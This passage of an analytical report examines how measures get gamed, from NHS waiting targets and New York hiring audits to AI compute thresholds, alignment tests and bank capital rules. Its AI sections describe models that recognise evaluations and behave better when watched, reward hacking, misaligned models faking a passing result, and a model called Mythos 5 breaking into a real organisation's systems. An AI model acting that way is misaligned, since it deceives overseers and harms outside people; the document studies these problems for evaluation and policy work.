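With these values, the denominator is 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.64) = 1.18. If B2 is 0.5, the numerator is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, and the best reward is 0.6/1.18 ≈ 0.51. If B2 is 1.25, the numerator is zero, and so is the best reward. The company should then pay her a fixed salary, even though it values her work on the classifier and can measure it.

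Noise affects only the denominator, so when B2 is 1.25, the best reward is zero even with a perfect measure of her work on the classifier. A company in that position can't fix the problem with a more precise benchmark.

The formula applies only if she does some unmeasured work without a reward for it, as Holmstrom and Milgrom assume teachers do. With these numbers, a reward of 0.51 reduces her effort on the search for new attacks by about 1.1 units, so she must have been putting in more than that. If she would never search without a reward, rewarding the measured work would displace nothing, and the best reward would be B1/(1 + r·σ²·C11) ≈ 0.67, however valuable the search was. Strong incentives therefore do the most damage among people who were already doing valuable work that nobody measured.

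Some businesses behave as the model predicts. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe fast-food chains whose franchisees paid at most 10% of sales in royalties and kept the rest, while managers of very similar company-owned restaurants typically received no bonus for sales or profits. A franchisee gains if the restaurant becomes more valuable, so she has a reason to look after it, but a manager with a large sales bonus might let it run down.

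### Health service targets in England

In the early 2000s, the British government published star ratings for English National Health Service (NHS) trusts, which run hospitals and ambulance services, based on about 50 kinds of targets. Managers of trusts that did badly could lose their jobs. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland did not adopt this system.

One target, in place since 1996, was for ambulances to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that some trusts still managed only 40% in 1999–2000. After it became a key target for the star ratings in 2002–03, even the worst trust reported nearly 70%.

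Inspectors then found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" some response times to under eight minutes. In accurate records, the number of responses falls gradually as the minutes pass, but some trusts' records had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly suggests that staff had reclassified slower responses. The definition of a life-threatening emergency was also loose enough that some trusts applied it to fewer than 10% of emergency calls and others to more than 50%.

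Hospitals also adapted. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, at least 25 patients lost their vision as a result. This is the multitask problem, with follow-up care as the unmeasured task. In 2004–05, hospitals reported dealing with 96% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey said their visit had been that short.

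Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of the reported improvement was real. They did note that by March 2003, almost nobody in England was officially waiting more than a year for planned hospital treatment, compared with 10% of people on waiting lists in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, tested whether the targets had caused the shorter waits. They used records of treated patients to compare the change in waits in England with the change in Scotland over the same years. Relative to Scotland, the average wait in England fell by 13 days, and the wait that only one patient in ten exceeded fell by 55 days. English hospitals also admitted 11% more patients for planned treatment, with no sign that they treated fewer emergencies or sent patients home sooner.

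Death rates after admission also fell relative to Scotland. But hospitals under more pressure from the targets had neither more nor fewer deaths than others, so the targets probably weren't the reason. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, found that waits in England improved relative to Scotland in both published and unpublished figures, though the estimated effect differed somewhat between the two.

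There was some manipulation here too. Hospitals that were close to missing a waiting target took more patients off the list, either temporarily or for good. Propper and colleagues found no sign that this harmed patients, but they measured outcomes only for treated patients, so their figures would exclude anyone who was taken off the list and never had an operation.

The two accounts are compatible. A clerk can turn a response time of eight and a half minutes into eight by changing one number, whereas a faster service needs more crews or better-placed vehicles. Faking an operation is harder than changing a recorded time. The government had also announced the waiting targets years ahead and provided extra money, so hospitals had the time and means to reorganise. One can often predict how people will adapt by listing all the ways they could improve the number, starting with the easiest and least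 risky for them, and asking which would reduce the harm.

### New York City's hiring audits

For many employers, the cheapest response to New York City's Local Law 144 was to publish nothing. The law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers employers who use software to score or rank job candidates. They must have the software independently audited for race and sex bias each year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75.

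The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. An outsider can't tell whether the other employers broke the law, used no such software or decided that their software didn't count.

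Nearly all the published audits had impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in discrimination cases. This may mean that the software was fair, or that employers with worse results decided the law didn't apply to them. The ratio is a reasonable measure of one kind of bias, but employers had so much control over which ratios were published that we can learn little from them about hiring in the city.

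The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. So few complaints are weak evidence of compliance, because job candidates seldom know what software an employer uses, and the city's hotline had misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls on the subject.

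A better rule might require every employer that uses software to rank candidates to register it, including those who think they are exempt, so that missing audits would be visible. This would also create paperwork for many employers whose software does nothing important.

### Training compute as a proxy for danger

Regulators also need a way to decide which AI models deserve close attention, preferably before training ends. Several chose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A US executive order of October 2023 required reports on models above 10²⁶, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's 2025 law on frontier models also uses 10²⁶.

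*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains why compute thresholds are attractive. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, developers can estimate in advance how much they will use, and outsiders can partly check the amount. A high threshold also spares small companies, which can't afford that much compute. Heim and Koessler recommended using the threshold as a first filter to select models for closer study, not to decide which safeguards a model needs.

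Compute has since become a weaker guide to capability. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better methods had halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the performance of a model that needed 10²⁵ operations could be matched two years later with about 1.3 × 10²⁴, an eighth as many.

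One example is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. The model uses 37 billion parameters to process each token, or piece of text, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common approximation is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek reported that the model performed comparably to leading models.

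Developers have also found ways to add capability without much more training. A small model can learn from a larger model's answers. The AI Act counts the compute a developer uses to generate training data, although that amount is hard to establish if the data came from another company's model. OpenAI's o1, which came out in September 2024, did better on hard problems when it spent longer on each answer, and a limit on training compute doesn't cover that extra computation.

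Developers had commercial reasons to want capable models that cost less, so all of this could have happened without any attempt to evade regulation. A fixed threshold can also cover too many models, because as companies spend more on training, even some models well behind the frontier cross it. Compute is still informative for comparing models built at the same time by similar methods. The European Commission can revise its threshold and can designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. But designating models this way requires officials to evaluate them individually, which the threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

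### Models that recognise a test

Hospital managers and employers usually know in advance about the measures they adapt to, but an AI model may adapt without being told. It could infer from details of a task, such as an invented company or an oddly convenient opportunity to misbehave, that it is probably being tested, and then act differently. Developers and outside testers have reported signs of this in recent frontier models. It seems to distort results more for some models and tests than for others, and nobody can reliably measure by how much.

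A model can behave this way without planning to deceive anyone. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* explains that the rewards developers use in training generally improve a model's behaviour but can also teach it to pursue the wrong goal, such as winning a test by breaking the rules. Similarly, a model that earned rewards for behaving well in artificial tasks may have learned to behave well in tasks that look artificial.

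*Calibrating alignment evals* argues that a pass rate of 97% can't be interpreted without knowing the test's sensitivity, the share of real failures it detects. If the test never raises a false alarm, a sensitivity of 99% implies a true failure rate of about 3%, and a sensitivity of 60% implies a rate of 5%. That difference may be tolerable. But if the model recognises the test and behaves well in 19 out of 20 cases where it would otherwise misbehave, the sensitivity is only 5% and the true failure rate is 60%.

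Keeping test questions secret doesn't solve this, because a model can recognise a test it has never seen. Believing that nothing is real can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 broke into a real organisation's systems after concluding that it was still in a simulation. An obviously artificial test may therefore overstate how badly a model would treat real people, or miss what it would do when it thinks nobody is checking.

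Testers can make tasks more realistic by building them from real work, but this is expensive and raises the chance that someone outside the test gets hurt. They can also compare test results with records of ordinary use, but that intrudes on users' privacy and finds harm only after it has happened. Researchers can try to suppress the internal activity that occurs when a model recognises a test, but the altered model may then differ in unintended ways from the one customers use.

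### Whether to train against an alignment test

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, considers a simpler case in which developers have many ideas for training a model, and 10% of these ideas produce an aligned one. They also have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. Out of 1,000 models, 90 of the 100 aligned ones pass, and so do 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. Passing the test therefore raises a model's chance of being aligned from 10% to 50%.

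This calculation applies if developers save the test until the end of training, throw away any model that fails and start again with another idea. They might instead penalise the model each time it fails during training. The post assumes that any misaligned model is only a small change away from one that passes. If so, training will probably make that change and leave the model misaligned. Every model then passes, and the chance that one is aligned is back to 10%.

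The post illustrates this with someone who wants to give a million pounds to a French speaker. If he stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence, the first to succeed will probably speak French. But if he puts the sentence and the prize on a poster, the first person to read it can look up the translation.

Saving the test until the end is expensive. Only 18% of models pass, so developers have to train between five and six on average to get one that does. A second, independent test of the same quality would raise the chance that a passing model is aligned from 50% to 90%. But only 9% of models would pass both tests, so developers would have to train about 11 models on average, and few would be willing to discard ten of their largest models.

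A commenter objected that the ideas may not succeed or fail independently. In an extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all of them work and a 90% chance that none do. If the first model passes, the chance that it is aligned is still 50%. But if the first fails and the second passes, the two results cancel out, and the chance that the second is aligned is only 10%. Developers who kept trying until something passed would then be too confident that it was aligned.

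The post also concedes that the test would help little if aligned models were much rarer or the test much worse. If 1% of models were aligned and they were only twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passed would have about a 2% chance of being aligned.

A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, disputes that developers should always keep the test out of training. Training on the test might make it less informative but also make more of the models aligned. If it raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60% and made the test useless, 60% of the models that passed would be aligned, compared with 50% if the test were kept out of training. The reply suggests that this might work early in training, before a model's values settle and while it is too weak to fake a good result. Developers who can afford only one training run have another reason to consider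 it, because they may have no other model to try if the first one fails the test.

Both arguments are sound given their assumptions, and nobody has measured the quantities needed to decide between them for a frontier model. But training against the only available test is the greater risk, because the developer can't then use that test to find out whether the training worked.

### Defences and their costs

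One compromise is to train on some tests and hold others back. The held-out tests should differ in kind from the rest, since tests that share a format or an AI judge can all be wrong in the same way. Held-out tests also become less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a test's score has a random error of about two points, and a developer uses it to choose among 100 equally good versions of a model. The winner's score will be about five points too high by chance. Developers therefore need to limit how often they use a held-out test and keep paying for new ones. Keeping the tests secret also prevents outside critics from checking whether the questions are any good.

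Rotating the measures makes it harder to prepare for any one of them. Bevan and Hood compare this with speed cameras, where drivers may know the locations but not which cameras are working. They suggest that a regulator explain in advance how it will choose what to check, but reveal the details only afterwards. Rotation also makes scores from different years harder to compare, and each new measure needs its own evidence that it tracks the harm. Running the old and new measures together for a while makes comparison easier but costs more.

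Audits deal with false reporting. When English auditors made spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002, they found errors in at least one waiting-time indicator at 19 of them and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. Without checks, honest managers might start gaming their own figures after seeing others get away with it. Bevan and Hood recommend visiting in person as well as checking data, because a visit can reveal problems that statistics miss. When inspectors visit nursing homes in the United States and Australia, a member of staff nearly always gives them a useful tip. But visits take time and require skilled inspectors.

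None of these defences gets people to do the work they neglect because nobody measures it. For that, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving measured and unmeasured work to different people where possible. A company could pay one team partly by the classifier's results and pay another a fixed salary to look for new attacks. The reward wouldn't distort the second team's work, but managers would have little evidence of whether that team was working hard or well.

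A regulator can also attach weaker consequences to a score. Some public management researchers call most performance indicators "tin openers rather than dials", meaning that a bad number should prompt an investigation rather than settle the matter. If a poor safety score led to an inspection instead of an automatic fine, a developer would gain less by inflating the score, but would also have less reason to improve. That drawback matters most when the score is hard to fake and improving it honestly reduces the harm, as with hospital waits in England.

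## Predicting how the wider system responds to a success

A safeguard can work as claimed, without anyone gaming the measure, and still fail to reduce total risk. Suppose it halves the risk of each use of an AI model. If people respond by using the model three times as much, total risk rises by half (0.5 × 3 = 1.5).

If the risk per use falls by a fraction r, total risk stays the same when use grows to 1/(1 − r) times its old level. A 25% increase in use therefore cancels a 20% cut in risk per use, a doubling cancels a 50% cut, and a tenfold increase cancels a 90% cut.

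Only the growth in use that the safeguard causes should count against it. If the safeguard halves the risk per use, and use triples when it would otherwise have doubled, total risk rises to 1.5 times its original level instead of 2 times, so the safeguard has reduced it by a quarter. A funder can often guess how much growth to expect by asking what was limiting use. A safer version of an AI model may bring in many more hospitals if they were avoiding it because it made too many mistakes, but will bring in few if they were avoiding it because of the price and the price stays the same.

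The break-even point is much lower for a safeguard that covers a single pathway. The classifier in the earlier example removed 90% of the risk on a pathway that accounted for a fifth of the total, which left 82% of the original risk. If the company releases the model more widely because the classifier works, use may grow on every pathway, including those the classifier doesn't cover. Growth of 22% would then cancel the whole gain (0.82 × 1.22 ≈ 1).

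A rise in total risk can still be worth accepting. If aeroplanes crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes did, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes, but few people would want to go back to that. Passengers bear most of the risk of flying and get most of the benefit, whereas many of the people a dangerous AI model puts at risk may have had no say in its release and may gain little from it.

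### When one repair makes another fault worse

A repair can also do harm if the fault it removes was limiting the damage from another. In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956, reprinted in 1973), Lipsey and Lancaster describe a simple economic model in which the best outcome requires several conditions to hold at once, such as every price equalling the full cost of producing one more unit. If one condition cannot be met, meeting all the others is generally no longer the best policy.

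Suppose one buyer would pay $100 for a polluting monopoly's product, the next $99, the next $98 and so on. Each unit costs $20 to make and does $30 of damage to the neighbours. The monopolist makes 40 units and sells them at $60, because selling more would mean cutting the price on every unit. Competing firms would expand until the price fell to $20, at 80 units. The best output is 50 units, where the last buyer values the product at $50, the combined cost of production and damage.

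The government could break up the monopoly, tax each unit by the amount of damage it causes, or do both. The net benefit in the table is what buyers think the product is worth, minus production costs and the damage.

| Policy | Units made if damage is $30 each | Net benefit if damage is $30 each | Net benefit if damage is $10 each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 40 | $1,200 | $2,000 |
| Competition only | 80 | $800 | $2,400 |
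| Tax only | 25 | $938 | $1,838 |
| Both | 50 | $1,250 | $2,450 |

At $30 of damage per unit, introducing either competition or the tax alone makes things worse, but introducing both helps. Competition alone doubles the pollution, while a monopolist that was already producing too little produces even less if the government only adds the tax.

The theorem gives no reason to expect that piecemeal reform usually does harm. In the same example, competition alone is an improvement whenever the damage is below $20 per unit. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that meeting the ideal conditions one at a time is a good policy in quite general circumstances, even when nobody can meet them all. Lipsey (2012) disputed this in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, arguing that the effect of any one change depends on its context. If Lipsey is right, neither reformers nor critics can rely on a general rule.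 A critic who says that a safeguard will backfire should name the other fault that the one being fixed was holding in check, and estimate its size.

A similar case could arise in AI if one developer came to dominate the market. Breaking up that developer would probably lower prices, but might also lead to more releases with less testing. Whether the break-up was worthwhile would depend on how much risk each release posed to outsiders, and on whether a regulator could control that risk at the same time.

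### What competitors do with safer technology

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, models how competitors might respond to an improvement in safety. Two states race to gain a decisive advantage from a risky technology. Each has a knowledge level from 1 to 3 and may learn enough in each round to move up a level. At level 3, a state can use the technology without risk.

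Before then, a state has to choose between speed and safety. It can wait and hope to learn more, or use the most capable version it can build. At level 2 it can also use a less capable version that it understands better. A more capable version improves a state's chance of winning but also raises the risk of a disaster. The winner gets a payoff of 0, the loser gets −e, and a disaster gives both states −1. The paper calls e enmity and sets it between 0 and 1, so a disaster is worse than losing.

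Making the most capable version safer lowers the risk each time a state uses it. It may also lead a state to use that version when it would otherwise have waited or chosen the less capable one. Total risk rises if the second effect is larger than the first.

In one of the paper's examples, e is 0.3, one state starts at level 2, and the other starts at level 1. Each state has a 25% chance of moving up a level each round. The less capable version carries a 5% risk of disaster for a state at level 2. The table shows the states' choices and the chance that the race ends in disaster, recalculated from the paper's inputs.

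| Risk per use of the most capable version | What the states do while one is ahead | What they do if the other catches up | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | Both wait | Both use the less capable version | 4% |
| 18% | The leader uses the less capable version and the other waits | Both use the most capable version | 9% |
| 15% | Both use the most capable version they have | Both use the most capable version | 16% |
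| 6% | Both use the most capable version they have | Both use the most capable version | 6% |

If researchers cut the risk per use from 25% to 15%, the chance of disaster would roughly quadruple, because at 25% both states were afraid to use the technology. Once both states use their most capable version at every stage, they have nothing riskier to switch to, so any further safety gain reduces total risk. But even at 6% per use, the race is more dangerous than it was at 25%.

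Bitter rivals reach that point sooner. When enmity (e) is 0.6, losing is so bad for states that they use their most capable version even at a fairly high risk of disaster, so safety research is more likely to reduce the total risk. Lower enmity never raises the total risk in the model, so better relations between the states are a more dependable remedy than safer technology.

Stafford and colleagues apply this to fully autonomous weapons. Major military powers have refrained from fielding such weapons for fear of killing civilians or escalating a crisis by mistake. A partial improvement in safety might convince them that the weapons were safe enough to field even though a substantial risk remained. Researchers might then do better to delay sharing their results until they can make the weapons much safer, or to work on a less powerful version that states could use instead.

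The percentages shouldn't be taken as forecasts. The model has only three levels of knowledge and a single prize, and the analysis assumes that the states settle into the least dangerous stable pattern. The model also describes states seeking strategic advantage, whereas AI companies can sell rival products for years without any of them winning outright.

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a related model of competition between companies. A safety breakthrough lets each company offer the same performance at less risk, but it also lets each company push performance further than it would have before. Competition can erase the entire safety gain. A safety improvement still reduces risk when companies are so close to the limit of what they can build that extra performance is prohibitively expensive, because they then have little opportunity to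 trade the added safety for performance.

Total risk is much less likely to rise in this version. It rises only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins, and Modeling Cooperation considers that result highly unlikely in practice. Based on the two models, a funder has more reason to worry that companies will offset some or all of a safety gain than that the gain will increase total risk.

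Both models also imply that giving a modest safeguard to the most careful developer might reduce risk less than giving it to the least careful one, if the least careful one would use it. A reckless company may already be doing nearly everything it can, while a careful one is holding something back that a new safeguard could lead it to release.

Extra capability can sometimes lead a developer to choose more safety. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* suggests that if a rushed but reasonable developer already has a very useful model, it may value a little more usefulness less and give up more of it for safety. Redwood Research thinks such trade-off models work poorly in some other situations, where what matters is political feasibility. For example, a manager might refuse a safety measure that requires little sacrifice because it would embarrass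 the company or reduce her department's power.

### Did RLHF make AI safer or just easier to sell?

AI researchers have argued for years over whether the success of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) backfired in this way. RLHF trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on it from 2017 to 2020. He thought the simplest plausible ways to make AI do what people want would involve people evaluating its actions, so researchers needed to learn how to train models on such evaluations. He also warned against assuming that all progress on RLHF was progress on alignment.

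Christiano's critics thought his work on RLHF had helped to start a commercial race. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in November 2022, and its popularity pushed other companies to rush out their own products. In the discussion of Christiano's post, one critic argued that RLHF could train models for a wider range of tasks than imitating example answers could. He also argued that RLHF made it easier to stop models from saying controversial things, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016 because users had got it to post racist messages. If fear of a similar incident was holding companies back, RLHF removed that obstacle.

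Christiano thought someone else would probably have developed RLHF, and said that another researcher, John Schulman, led the team that built ChatGPT. This did not persuade the critic, because Schulman was also motivated by safety. Others questioned whether RLHF was the important factor in ChatGPT's success. Companies could make a model follow instructions fairly well by training it on good answers, without reinforcement learning. Programmers already had access to a similar model through OpenAI's paid service, and it had not attracted comparable attention. These critics attributed ChatGPT's popularity mainly to its simple chat window, which anyone could use.

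That earlier model's history counts against the critics because it suggests that a well-behaved model wasn't enough for commercial success, but it doesn't show that the chat window would have succeeded with a badly behaved one. RLHF probably led to widespread commercial use sooner, though how much sooner depends on when someone would otherwise have found a good enough substitute.

The availability of substitutes weakens both the case against the research and the case for it. If another team would have developed RLHF six months later, Christiano's work sped up commercial use by at most about six months, and it brought forward any safety benefit by only about as long. Someone who excuses the research because others would have done it anyway can't also give it full credit for making today's models safer.

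Nobody has measured either effect well enough to settle the dispute. A funder considering similar research today can at least ask whether the problem it addresses also keeps customers away. A method that stops a model from embarrassing the company that owns it may quickly lead to wider release. A method for detecting whether a model is secretly pursuing its own goals has less obvious commercial value, unless customers or the company's staff are already refusing to use the model because they suspect it is.

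### Safe banks in an unsafe system

Before the financial crisis of 2007–2008, bank regulators mostly tried to protect the financial system by making each bank safe. They relied heavily on the ratio of a bank's capital to its risk-weighted assets. Capital is the part of a bank's funding, mainly shareholders' money, that can absorb losses. To calculate its risk-weighted assets, a bank multiplies the value of each asset by a weight meant to reflect its risk, so a safe government bond may count for nothing and a risky loan for its full value.

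*The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation* (2009) calls it a fallacy of composition to assume that safe banks add up to a safe system. A single bank acts prudently when it sells an asset that has become riskier, but if many banks do the same, the asset's price collapses and they all have to sell more.

Suppose a bank has $100 of assets and $5 of capital, and must keep its capital at 5% of its assets. If the assets lose 1% of their value, it has $99 of assets and $4 of capital. To get back to 5%, it has to shrink to $80 of assets by selling $19 worth and repaying debt. If other banks are selling too and prices fall another 1%, the bank has only $3.20 of capital left and has to shrink to $64 of assets. The rule makes a single bank safer, but when many banks follow it at once, their sales lower prices and reduce one another's capital.

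The report recommended keeping rules for individual banks, which it considered necessary but insufficient. Regulators would add a capital requirement that rose when lending and debt grew unusually fast, so that banks built up extra in a boom and could draw on it afterwards. They would also require more capital from banks that funded long-term assets with short-term loans. The British bank Northern Rock might have survived with the same assets if it had borrowed for longer periods.

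The risk weights also caused problems. The Cato Institute reproduces a chart by Andrew Haldane, then a senior official at the Bank of England, in which the average risk weight at a sample of international banks fell from just over 70% in 1994 to about 40% in 2011. At those averages, a bank with capital equal to 8% of its risk-weighted assets would have had about $5.60 of capital for every $100 of assets in 1994 and $3.20 in 2011. Some banks may have moved into safer assets, but the weights also rewarded banks for finding assets that were riskier than the rules assumed, as Goodhart's law would predict.

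### A simple ratio against a complex one

If regulators had failed because their analysis wasn't detailed enough, their most detailed measure should at least have identified the weakest banks. *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012) tested this on about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. It counted 37 of them as failures because they later went through a formal resolution or needed government intervention.

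The banks that failed had leverage ratios 1.2 percentage points lower on average than those that survived, but their risk-weighted capital ratios were not significantly lower. The leverage ratio is capital divided by total assets, with no adjustment for risk. The international rules behind the risk-weighted ratio grew from 30 pages in 1988 to 347 in 2004. A large bank might need to estimate millions of quantities, often from data that covered barely one financial crisis.

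The ranking reversed among about 8,500 mostly small American banks, of which 442 failed. The risk-weighted ratio predicted failure, but the leverage ratio did not do so reliably. One possible reason is that American regulators already limited leverage, which gave banks an incentive to seek riskier assets within the limit. Another is that small banks are simple enough for a detailed measure to describe well. Yang, in *Predicting bank failures*, also found that the leverage ratio was the better predictor for large banks, while both ratios helped predict failure among smaller ones.

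Haldane and Madouros then tested how much data a more complicated model needs. They fitted a model with five indicators of a bank's health to random samples of the American banks and used it to predict failures among the rest. With a sample of 100 banks, the model did worse than any one of the five indicators alone. It even did worse than assuming the same chance of failure for every bank. With 1,000 banks, it still did worse than a single measure of how much cash and other easily sold assets a bank held.

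These results give reason to doubt that a big enough model of the AI industry will show where the danger lies. There are far fewer than 100 frontier developers, and none has yet caused the kind of catastrophe such a model would need to predict. An analyst with 50 variables and data on a dozen companies could build a model that fits everything that has happened so far but predicts almost nothing.

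A combination of simple measures can work better than any one of them. Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) examined 76 large banks and found that the leverage ratio was the best single predictor of failure and the risk-weighted ratio the worst. But a regulator who wanted to catch more than 80% of the failures did better by combining both ratios with a measure of stable funding and flagging any bank that fell below any of the three thresholds. The combination also allowed looser limits. To catch 85% of failures, the leverage threshold had to be 5% on its own, but only 4.15% alongside the other two.

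Buckmann and colleagues found that the risk-weighted ratio was the better predictor in North America, where regulators already limited leverage before the crisis. The leverage ratio was better in the rest of the world, where regulators had limited only the risk-weighted ratio. This fits Goodhart's law, though the banks in the two regions may also have faced different risks.

The leverage ratio also offers some evidence on how much of a safety gain banks offset by taking more risk. A bank that must hold more capital against every asset, however safe, has a reason to choose riskier assets that pay more. In *The Leverage Ratio, Risk Taking and Bank Stability*, Grill, Lang and Smith found that banks subject to such a rule took slightly more risk, but that the extra capital more than made up for it. Their analysis of a large sample of European banks suggested that the rule would make highly leveraged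 banks significantly less likely to fail. Banks compete intensely, so this is a counterexample to the idea that competitors always offset all of a safety gain.

None of these predictors deals with banks selling at the same time. In the example above, a simple leverage rule caused the sales. Regulators needed a theory of how banks affect one another to discover this problem, but the theory could be short. Banks that follow the same rule and own the same assets will tend to sell together, and a regulator can check how many banks do both without estimating millions of quantities.

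### Competition and the promise to pause

Competition can also weaken a company's existing safety commitments. In 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing the development of more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. It rewrote that policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

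A reasonable argument supports the change. Suppose five developers have equal shares of the market, and the most careful one causes half as much risk per use as each of the others. If each of the others contributes one unit of risk, the total is 4.5. If the careful developer pauses and its customers move to the other four, the total rises by about 11%, to 5. This is the second-best problem again, because a pause would help if every developer joined but does harm when one pauses alone.

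But every developer can consider itself the careful one. If all five adopted the same condition, none would pause in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners may be greatest. The example also assumes that customers switch immediately and that a pause has no influence on rivals or governments. A well-known company that stopped work and explained why might persuade a regulator to act. Anthropic's new condition refers directly to competitors, which is good evidence that competition mattered to the decision, but not that it was the only reason.

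Two proposals later in 2026 aimed to change the competition itself: a July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the essay and promised to match that commitment. ETV Bharat reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, however, implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

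Placing outside evaluators in AI companies is a fairly narrow measure, and people could check within months whether the evaluators had arrived and what they were allowed to see. Their presence wouldn't slow anyone down by itself, but it could make an agreement on pace easier to reach, because a company is more likely to wait if it can verify that its rivals are waiting too. But evaluators might also reveal that two companies are almost level, and each might then take more risks to get ahead.

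Release dates would offer some evidence of whether such an agreement was working. A delay by a company with a comfortable lead would be weak evidence, since such a company loses little by waiting. The evidence would be stronger if a company that was behind held back a model it was ready to sell until the agreed tests were finished.

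## Holding systemic analysis to a standard of evidence

Someone who believes that competition makes AI companies careless can defend the belief whatever the companies do. If a company releases a model early, they can say that rivals pushed it to, and if it delays the model, they can say that it was protecting its reputation against those rivals. A belief that fits both outcomes can't be tested by them, and it doesn't help a regulator predict which one will happen.

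The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes a similar complaint about warnings that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. According to *Why They Disagree* (2025), he argues that claims with no testable hypothesis are religious speculation, and that extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof. His complaint doesn't show that the danger is unreal, because an untested claim may still be true. But it is reasonable to ask anyone who warns of a systemic danger what they would expect to see if they were wrong, and to ask the same of optimists who are sure society will adapt.

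Systemic analyses fail in other ways too. Some link a cause to a harm without giving the steps between them. For example, the claim "Capitalism makes AI dangerous" doesn't specify who would act differently under another system, so there is no step to check. Some have no limit on which causes they can include, so whenever an explanation fails, the analyst can explain the failure away by adding more causes, such as rivalry between states. Others propose changing the whole system without identifying anyone who could begin the change, so a funder can pay only for more analysis.

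### How people might gradually lose influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control of their future without any AI system rebelling or suddenly becoming much more capable. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because all three depend on human work and thought. Because of that dependence, rulers and companies that neglect people eventually suffer for it.

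In the economy, the process starts when companies replace workers with AI. An AI system can work day and night and be copied for the price of the computing. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that don't. People also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which speeds up the change. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending is about 70%. As wages shrink relative to the economy, people's spending power shrinks too, and companies have less reason to produce what people need.

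Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that can fund itself by taxing AI companies loses less by ignoring its citizens, and automated police don't refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to rentier states, which depend less on their citizens because their income comes from oil or similar sources.

Ideas have also depended on people, so a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. That limit weakens once AI systems create and pass on much of the culture. Kulveit and colleagues see an early sign of this in "Sydney", a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered training data, and models from other companies could later adopt the same personality with little prompting. The example is weak, since people did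 most of the spreading and the personality did little harm.

Pressure in one area then spreads to the others. A company that profits from automation can spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising, which can bring it friendlier laws, more customers and higher profits. A remedy in one area can also move the problem to another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they need, but they rely on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues expect people either to stay comfortable while losing influence or, worse, to be unable to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

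They do state a mechanism, so critics can dispute particular steps. The steps also determine the remedy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual disempowerment as a simpler chain, in which AI becomes more capable and so more widely used, people lose their jobs, and they can't afford to live. A guaranteed income would break that chain. On Kulveit and colleagues' account, the same income could leave people more exposed. A funder who wants to support work on gradual disempowerment should find out which chain the applicants have in mind.

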